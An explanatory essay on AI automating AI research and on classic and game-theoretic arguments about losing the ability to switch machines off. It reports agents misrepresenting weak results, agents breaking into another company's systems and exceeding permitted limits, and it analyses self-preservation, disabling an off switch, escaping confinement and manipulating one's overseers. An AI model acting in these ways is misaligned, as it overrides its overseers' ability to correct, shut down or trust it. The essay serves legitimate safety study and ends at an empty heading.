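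The best-known outside measure of how well models perform set tasks is METR's *time horizon*. METR records how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours.

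METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model fails half the time. It can no longer do this precisely for the best models because it has too few tasks long enough for them to fail often. For Mythos Preview, it could only report a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

Forecasts based on these horizons also depend heavily on the choice of trend. The horizon used to double about every seven months, but Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put it at about three months since 2024, and note that this trend would bring tasks that take several months within reach by mid-2028. If the horizon was 12 hours in March 2026 and doubles every seven months, it will reach 192 hours by July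 2028, or a little over a month of full-time work. A four-month doubling time gives about nine months of work, and a three-month one gives nearly four years. The model would still fail half the time at tasks of these lengths.

### Running projects

The strongest claim that AI can run a research project comes from Anthropic, which in April 2026 published an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 worth of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

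However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents could always use the score to check whether they were doing better. This makes the project more like a very large assigned task than like most research, where part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested projects without such a number. They obtained the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the findings. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 one of the questions, six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers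 who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper. They knew the subject far better than an ordinary reviewer.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small handmade or synthetic datasets. They then presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

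The agents had been told to send their drafts to AI reviewers, who never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software gave similar results, so the failure was probably not specific to one model. Neither run used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later, and the result may not hold for newer models.

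Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system whose paper was accepted at a workshop of a leading conference, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the paper was one of three submitted. They also cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process, so one acceptance is weak evidence that a system can do good research.

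Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the human's in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. This sample favoured the models because it included only moments when the human had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the human's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

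In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which Chan and colleagues describe as completing the work with only high-level human supervision. They report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The August figure is also higher than one would expect from the results of Kirgis and colleagues. This may be because much research inside a company is well-defined engineering, at which their agents did well, or because the models improved over the summer. We can't tell which from the published figures.

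### Why the whole speeds up less than the parts

Suppose AI does 26 per cent of a company's research without taking up any staff time, and the other 74 per cent takes as long as before. The company then finishes in 74 per cent of the time, so it works about 35 per cent faster. If AI did 50 per cent of the research, the company would be twice as fast, and at 90 per cent it would be ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. It means automation has a modest effect at first and a very large one when it is nearly complete, so slow overall progress today is only weak evidence about what nearly complete automation would do.

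The remaining work may also grow. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck, and its staff have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend an increasing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Training time and the need for chips also limit how much AI can speed up research. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, however quickly AI does the preparation. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how far that can go. Experiments also need chips. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but it had added so much computing power since 2025 that it could not credit the rise to AI alone.

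Researchers disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and finds that hard to believe. Its author guesses that 5 times would be enough, and believes that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project would imply about 8.

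If the fourfold gain in the staff survey is real, and each 1 per cent that people speed up always raises progress by the same percentage, then progress would be about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. The Redwood post says its author would radically shorten his forecasts if he believed the fourfold figure.

The models' test scores also do not yet show how much AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years it covers as in the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. But AI was then writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so it can hardly have caused much of either change. Epoch AI notes that the changes roughly coincided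 with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with greater use of training by trial and error.

### Building a successor without people

No company claims to have reached the last stage. Anthropic wrote in June that it was "not there yet" and that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, though it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. It thought the most likely outcome was that AI would do most of the development while people still chose the direction and judged the results. OpenAI wrote in its September post that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

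Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading figures in the industry believed the singularity had arrived, in the sense that machines had begun to accelerate their own evolution. They may be right by that definition, since AI already helps to build AI, but even a small acceleration would meet it, and Good had something much larger in mind. Specialists were more divided at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Some saw the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, and others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

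The most prominent assessment is a paper by Chan and colleagues, published in late September 2026. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They conclude that one is possible and consistent with the evidence, which they call preliminary and mixed. In their view, the gains from automation have "not yet reached the threshold" for an explosion, but newer systems are probably approaching it.

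Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers a company could replace once AI reached expert level. OpenAI has enough chips to generate around 10 trillion *tokens*, or fragments of text, a day. In one test, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, so the low estimate is 2 million. The leading companies now employ a few thousand people. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

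They then calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation, starting from an estimate that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. Using the middle of the published estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, they find that each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and by the end progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

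The five-week figure appeared in headlines, including the one on 董's article *AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on a Chinese financial news site. But the 17-month period begins only when AI does all the research, and the calculation leaves out shortages of chips and data. In two of the three research areas, r could plausibly be below 1, in which case progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that economists have checked equations of this type only against growth of a few per cent a year.

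The paper carries weight because people who disagree about much else signed it, but it contains little new evidence. Its statement about the threshold relies on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, and its figures on automation come from the companies. Clark also co-wrote the Anthropic report that supplied some of those figures. The paper recommends that governments require standard reports from AI companies that include how they divide their research spending. Outsiders can't tell how close the threshold is without those numbers.

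### Calls to slow down

Pachocki had already called for restraint on 6 September, the day OpenAI announced its research intern. He wrote that the moment "calls for extreme caution", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). He thought AI was becoming harder for people to understand and control, and would soon be able to improve itself without them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

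Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month. Both companies also agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*. Evaluators with enough access could check figures that only the companies can produce today.

In June Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It thought a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. Verification is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly carried on might gain the lead. Chalmers's cadets at West Point had made much the same point about governments.

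OpenAI has since shown that even a company's limits on its own work can have less effect than they seem to. In July, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, it paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

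## Why people might be unable to keep control

Greater intelligence does not by itself give power over others. Physicists and chess champions seldom run countries, and a machine could outdo every researcher while running on computers that people own and can switch off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, quote a 1951 radio address in which Turing said that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He added that even then the human species should feel greatly humbled.

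Anyone who predicts that people will lose control of machines has to explain why switching the machines off would fail. Minsky, Good, Wiener and Vinge each gave a different explanation. A general theory of why a machine would resist being shut down came later.

### When switching off costs too much

According to Darrach, Minsky thought people would depend too much on computer systems to switch them off. He said that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its entire economy "is like cutting off its food supply". He also said the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, so if the Americans switched off their system, the Russians "would have us at their mercy". Minsky disputed quotations in the article, but the argument does not depend on who made it.

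Suppose shutting down an AI system would cost a country $100 billion, and officials see a 5 per cent chance that the system will otherwise do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, less than the cost of a shutdown, so they leave the system running. They should switch it off only if the chance rises above 10 per cent. If the country later relies on the system so heavily that a shutdown would cost $500 billion, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. Officials could therefore reason correctly at every stage and still leave a dangerous system running until it was too late to prevent the damage.

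People can sometimes take over from a machine. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, recounts the American critic Lewis Mumford's story about the astronaut John Glenn. When the automatic controls of Glenn's spacecraft began to malfunction, he insisted on steering it himself and sent the message "Let man take over!" But Glenn was a trained pilot with a single craft to fly. Nobody could run a national economy by hand at short notice, especially after the people who used to do the work had retired.

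Still, people could shut down a system they depend on, though doing so would be disruptive. A country could reduce the disruption by keeping older systems as a backup, or by buying from several suppliers and switching off one system at a time. Dependence is also different from a loss of control. Cities depend on the power grid, for example, but it does not control them. People lose control only if a system they depend on too heavily to switch off also does things they want to stop, and Minsky's comparison does not explain why it would.

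Rivalry between countries makes caution harder. In a 1966 passage quoted by lukeprog, a writer named Cade described a dilemma for any government with a superhumanly intelligent machine. Restricting the machine's information would make its advice worse, but imposing no restrictions would in effect surrender the nation to the machine's judgement. Cade expected a country led by such a machine to rise quickly to world domination, much like a project with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries would then have to accept "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a country that already had them.

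No government would want to be the only one to switch off its machine, just as none would want to be the only one to ban building such machines. The pressure to keep the machines running depends on how much better their decisions are than people's. If they were only slightly better, a government could keep people in charge without falling far behind.

### Choosing who guards the switch

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine might protect its power supply by giving advice. In a passage from his 1970 article that lukeprog quotes, he answered people who wanted to stand ready to cut the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have the public ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, have the authorities imprison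 or execute them.

Until the robots arrive, the machine in this story has no physical power and relies on people to accept its advice. The early advice is ordinary, since any consultant might recommend experienced and well-paid staff. An official who checked each recommendation separately might find nothing wrong with it.

Replacing the operators is the important step, because people can refuse to do what a system requires of them. According to Hong, Mumford argued in 1964 that large, centralised technical systems had always had one serious weakness, their dependence on people who resisted and sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought automation had now overcome it. An alarmed human operator can pull the plug without permission, and replacing operators with robots that the machine directs removes that safeguard.

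Organisations already know how to guard against advisers who favour themselves. A company does not let its managers choose who investigates them, and a government could likewise forbid a machine to advise on its own supervision. The machine might get around this rule, for instance by proposing a retirement policy for the whole civil service, but only if nobody noticed how the policy would affect its operators.

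Good also assumed that the machine would have a reason to keep running. He recognised this assumption and concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

### Too fast and too literal

Machines without any motives of their own could also get out of control. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always interfere with it. His main example was IBM's checkers program, which periodically reviewed past games, worked out which way of scoring positions best matched the games it had won, and then played using that scoring. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

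Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but the machine might finish its task long before they understood it. They could then be too late to stop it, like a driver who has working brakes but reacts too slowly to avoid a wall.

He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient cannot stand up because his muscles send no signals about his position, even though they may be healthy. Someone with a working off switch could be equally helpless if they learned too late that something was wrong.

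Wiener also worried that machines, like the magic in fairy tales, carry out requests literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise production. It might bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

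His most serious example was a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

The danger arises when a machine acts quickly and follows its instructions literally. If the factory owner counted his bottles every week, he could easily correct the mistake. Even a very fast machine would do no harm if its instructions were exactly right. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Minsky repeated this point in his 1984 warning about wishes.

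Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. This comparison is the weakest part of his case, because a slave has desires of his own, which slavery frustrates, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any.

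### Samuel's objection

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In an extract on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* page, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argues that, unless it malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified.

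Samuel was right that his program had no wish to beat him, but it beat him anyway. He had specified how it should learn but not what it would learn. His objection counts against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves, but it doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which can ruin its owner without having a will. Samuel also concedes something to Wiener when he mentions subsidiary intentions, because a machine that derives intermediate aims from its instructions may derive some that its programmer never thought of.

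Two decades later, Samuel had not changed his mind. In draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. He preferred a paper from about 1952, in which Wiener had located the danger in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in an independent will. Yet that phrase describes the bottle factory and the war machine well, so the two men disagreed more about the size of the danger than about its kind.

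Samuel could point to twenty years in which computers had done far more good than harm. That record is a poor guide to machines that think faster and better than the people supervising them, because those early computers did narrow tasks under close supervision.

### Locking the machine up

An obvious precaution, which Drexler recommended, is to confine a dangerous machine so that it can think but not act. Vinge considered such confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine that they were locked in their own homes, with limited access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. In five years, the masters would do only as much thinking as the prisoner does in a little over two and a half minutes.

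But the masters can spend months checking an answer before they act on it. Whether this protects them depends on the question. A proof of a theorem may be very hard to find, but a simple program can check it, so they could use the machine for mathematics with little risk. A plan to reform the banking system contains thousands of judgements that nobody can verify in advance, and people might miss a hidden purpose however carefully they inspected the plan. Confinement is therefore safest for questions whose answers people can check, which excludes much of what governments and companies would want to ask.

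Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind, such as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to injure people. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines.

Strict rules might work for builders patient enough to use them and still fail to protect the world, because another builder was less patient. But buyers do not always prefer the unrestricted version. A bank would probably pay more for a system that reliably follows its instructions than for a slightly more intelligent one that doesn't. Competition favours dangerous machines only if the danger falls mainly on people other than the buyers, or if buyers notice it too late.

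### Goals that serve other goals

Good and Vinge both imagined machines that wanted to escape human control, but neither explained where that motive would come from. Omohundro (2008) offered a general explanation in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies they would show unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. For example, a system that seeks a goal has reason to model its own operation and improve itself, because it will then achieve more of the goal.

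Self-preservation is the drive that matters most for the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain Omohundro's point that even a robot indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would prevent it from achieving its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of those colleagues, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If it disables the switch, it always succeeds. So if disabling the switch has no drawback, the robot will do it, even though it doesn't fear death or feel hostile to anyone.

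If people would catch and scrap the robot in 10 per cent of its attempts to disable the switch, it would achieve its goal only 90 per cent of the time by interfering, and would do better to leave the switch alone. The same goal can make a robot obey when the risk of being caught is high enough and resist when the risk is lower. A weak machine's good behaviour is therefore uncertain evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

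Bostrom developed the theory in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*. His list of instrumental goals includes staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine that tries to preserve its goals has a reason to resist correction as well as shutdown, because correction would change them. Novelists had some of these ideas earlier. lukeprog mentions Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a computer program tries to survive and gather resources, then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

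Bostrom combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a machine intelligent enough to take control may not be wise enough to use it well. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently rational being would discover what is morally right and be moved to do it. Relying on this would be risky, since people often know what is right and do something else.

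The orthogonality thesis, though, is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not by itself show that a harmful goal is likely, because developers do not choose goals at random. Instrumental goals also vary in strength. A system that has to make as much money as possible forever could always use more resources, while one that has to translate a single document by noon has little use for them. Omohundro's definition of the drives also leaves room for designers to counteract them, if they know how.

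Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods give designers no reliable way to set an AI system's goals. Developers don't write the goals line by line but adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and it may acquire aims that merely happened to accompany good behaviour there. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. People inherited a taste for sweetness rather than for energy itself, and they now make sweeteners without any calories.

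Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would resist correction, for the instrumental reasons Bostrom listed, and would succeed. People would not survive the mistake, so they could not learn from it. Both writers therefore want governments to stop anyone from building such a machine.

The sweetener example is good evidence that training can produce unintended aims, but weaker evidence that people could not find and correct them. No one checked the results of evolution, whereas developers can test a system, look for signs of its aims in its internal workings and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods that work on a weak system may fail on one strong enough to escape correction, as the coffee robot illustrates. But their claim that people would get only one attempt depends on how suddenly machines become that strong. If the change took many years,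 people might survive several smaller failures and learn from them.

### Does a machine need a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the psychologist Steven Pinker think such fears confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance that many humans have. They argue that people and some other social animals compete for dominance because evolution rewarded those who did, a history machines do not share. In their view, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and ruling others is just one possible goal. LeCun expects engineers to choose the objectives of AI systems and to include limits that keep them from doing harm.

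The two men are right that intelligence does not include a wish to dominate, and the orthogonality thesis implies the same. But according to the argument from instrumental goals, a machine without that wish may still seek power as a means to another goal. The coffee robot has no interest in power, and it disables the switch only because a shutdown would interrupt the delivery.

People still disagree about whether engineers can specify goals and limits well enough. LeCun is optimistic because engineers have made other dangerous machines safe through repeated testing and improvement. Pinker doubts that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be foolish enough to hand it control without testing it. The best answer to Pinker comes from the arguments about dependence and rivalry. People might hand over control in small steps, each sensible at the time, under pressure from competitors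 who tested less.

In 2026, AI agents at more than one company went beyond what their developers had permitted. This shows that systems can cross limits without anyone intending it, though it does not show that the agents sought power for its own sake or that people could no longer stop them.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what kind of machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for a human. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass her oversight, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer to her by telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow the action or switch it off.

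Suppose that the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better by 4 because the human allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. Her decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Even if the robot were 99 per cent sure the action was good, deferring would be worth 9.9, while acting would be worth 9.8.

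People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring becomes:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 2, the value of acting without her, only if e, the chance that she is wrong, is below 0.4. If she is wrong 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 5, and the robot still waits for her. If she is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 1, and the robot does better to disable the switch and act.

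The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. More generally, if a robot in this example favours acting and thinks the action is good with probability p, deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p, meaning that the human is less likely to be mistaken than the robot. At 95 per cent confidence, the robot defers only to somebody who is wrong less than one time in twenty. If it is certain, it acts whenever there is any chance of human error.

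Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. A responsible designer would not give the child an off switch.

Their fuller model allows for people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is:

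Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value to her, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer if it is uncertain about the action's value and if her decisions depend on that value. If she pressed the switch at random, E[π′] would be zero. Only the expected loss from deferring would remain, and the robot would have as much reason to guard against her as against any other random shutdown.

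A superintelligence may be difficult to control with an off switch. As the machine gets better at judging what people want, it becomes more confident in its judgment, while people go on making mistakes at about the same rate, so it has less and less reason to defer to them. This does people little harm if the machine's confidence is justified, but if it is overconfident, they lose the ability to correct it when they most need to.

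Designers could make the robot less certain, but that makes it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot so certain that it has little incentive to let an irrational human switch it off and one so uncertain that it is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, so people may find oversight harder to preserve as the machine's decisions become more complex.

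In a later model, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates her preferences so that the robot can estimate them with machine learning. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then not always. The practical advice is to avoid building AI systems on models that don't account for their own uncertainty.

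The original game also covers only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn what she wants in other ways might disable the switch, find out for itself, and then decide whether to act.

The most important assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the human, which is not true of the coffee robot. If it values a delivered cup at 10 whatever she thinks, acting is worth 10, and deferring is worth 10 multiplied by the chance that she lets it go on. It learns nothing about its own goal from her judgement, so it has no reason to wait for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and others tried in 2015 to make a robot with a given goal accept a shutdown, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Uncertainty can help keep a machine correctable once its builders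 have given it the right purpose, but they still have to solve Wiener's problem of how to put that purpose into it.

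## What it would mean to be kept as pets

A machine that took control might not aim to harm people. Minsky's reported joke describes such an outcome, in which humanity survives, perhaps comfortably, but no longer decides anything important. A pet has food, shelter and a vet, and is usually safer than it would be in the wild. But its owner decides where it can go, whether it can breed and when to put it down.

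Pets are only one of several groups that live alongside somebody stronger, and comparisons between people and machines often mix these groups up:

| Group | Why the stronger party puts up with it | Who controls its life |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | Affection and company | The owner |
| Livestock | Meat, milk, wool or work | The owner, with an eye to profit |
| Wildlife | It is not in the way yet | Nobody, until someone wants the land |
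| Children | Affection and duty | The parents, within the law, until the children grow up |
| Citizens | They have rights and can enforce them | The citizens themselves, under laws they help to make |

How long the arrangement lasts depends partly on why the stronger party keeps the weaker one. A dairy farmer who switches to growing wheat no longer needs the cows, but most people keep a dog that has grown too old to guard the house. Humans kept as pets would depend on the machine's lasting affection rather than on their usefulness to it.

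### Horses, dogs, gorillas and babies

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity in "the supremacy of the earth". He thought people were creating their own successors by constantly improving machines. Humans would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off than in their present wild state. He reasoned that people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly on the whole, and that even eating meat has added more to the animals' happiness than it has taken away.

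Butler expected kindness from the machines because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. This is a reason to look after livestock or servants rather than pets, and it stops applying once machines can do the work themselves. Butler recognised this, writing that machines would depend on people until they developed reproductive organs of their own, a development he could hardly imagine. Eighty-five years later, von Neumann gave a theoretical description of a machine that could reproduce itself.

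It is hard to tell how much of the letter Butler meant seriously. He signed it "Cellarius", and in a footnote he solemnly identified the bump under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ. After promising people a comfortable future, he called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, a fictional treatise attributes the comforting argument to people its author despises, and calls the future they expect "so dishonourable". In that future the machines rule people "with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us", so the complaint is about humanity's status rather than its suffering.

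Claude Shannon compared people with dogs for a different purpose. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni*, Liversidge (1987) asked him whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and could visualise a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Earlier in the interview, he had said he was "rooting for machines" when Liversidge asked whether he found the growing strength of chess computers depressing.

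The popular version of the quotation combines these two answers. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, for instance, presents Shannon as looking forward to a time when people are like dogs "and I'm rooting for the machines", as if he wanted robots to own people. *Omni* printed the interview in a slightly different form, so its editors may have joined the answers. Either way, Shannon was talking about friendship and chess. According to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, based on a 1989 visit, he thought machines could think but doubted that they "would take over".

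Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak came to like the idea of being a pet. He was worried at first, and Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak* quotes him wondering whether people would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on". By June 2015, according to Time's *Apple's Co-founder*, he told a technology conference in Texas that robots would be in charge in hundreds of years and that this would "turn out really good for humans". He expected robots to be intelligent enough to keep people as part of nature. The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* reports his joke that he now fed his dog fillet steak and chicken every night because "do unto others".

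Keeping people as part of nature would make them wildlife in a reserve rather than family dogs. Park rangers protect a herd of deer without pampering each animal, and may shoot some if the herd grows too large. The joke also depends on machines copying human morals, since no robot would owe Wozniak anything for how he treated his dog.

In the same year Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, discussed the dangers of superintelligence with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson in StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*. Tyson asked whether machines would domesticate people. Musk answered that "we'll be like a pet labrador if we're lucky", as quoted in Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots*. As in Minsky's version, the words "if we're lucky" make this a warning that most other outcomes would be worse.

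Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* uses a wild animal instead. In what he called the "gorilla problem," the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. People bear gorillas no ill will, but they hunt them and clear their forests. Russell asked whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. His example has an advantage over the others because it really happened, between two species of unequal intelligence. But people can try to choose the goals of the machines they build, whereas gorillas had no influence over what humans would want.

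In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton suggested what those goals might be. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and he wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. This reversed the roles Minsky had imagined in 1994, when he described machines as humanity's children.

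A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. It can get her out of bed by crying, but she decides where it lives and whether it is vaccinated. Human babies also grow up, and a good mother helps them to become independent. People might never catch up with a superintelligence, and if they stayed dependent on it, they would be in much the same position as pets. The proposal's one real strength is that a machine that cared about people would have a reason to go on caring, because keeping its final goals is an instrumental goal for almost any machine. Its builders would still face Wiener's problem of giving it the right purpose.

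### Would a machine want pets?

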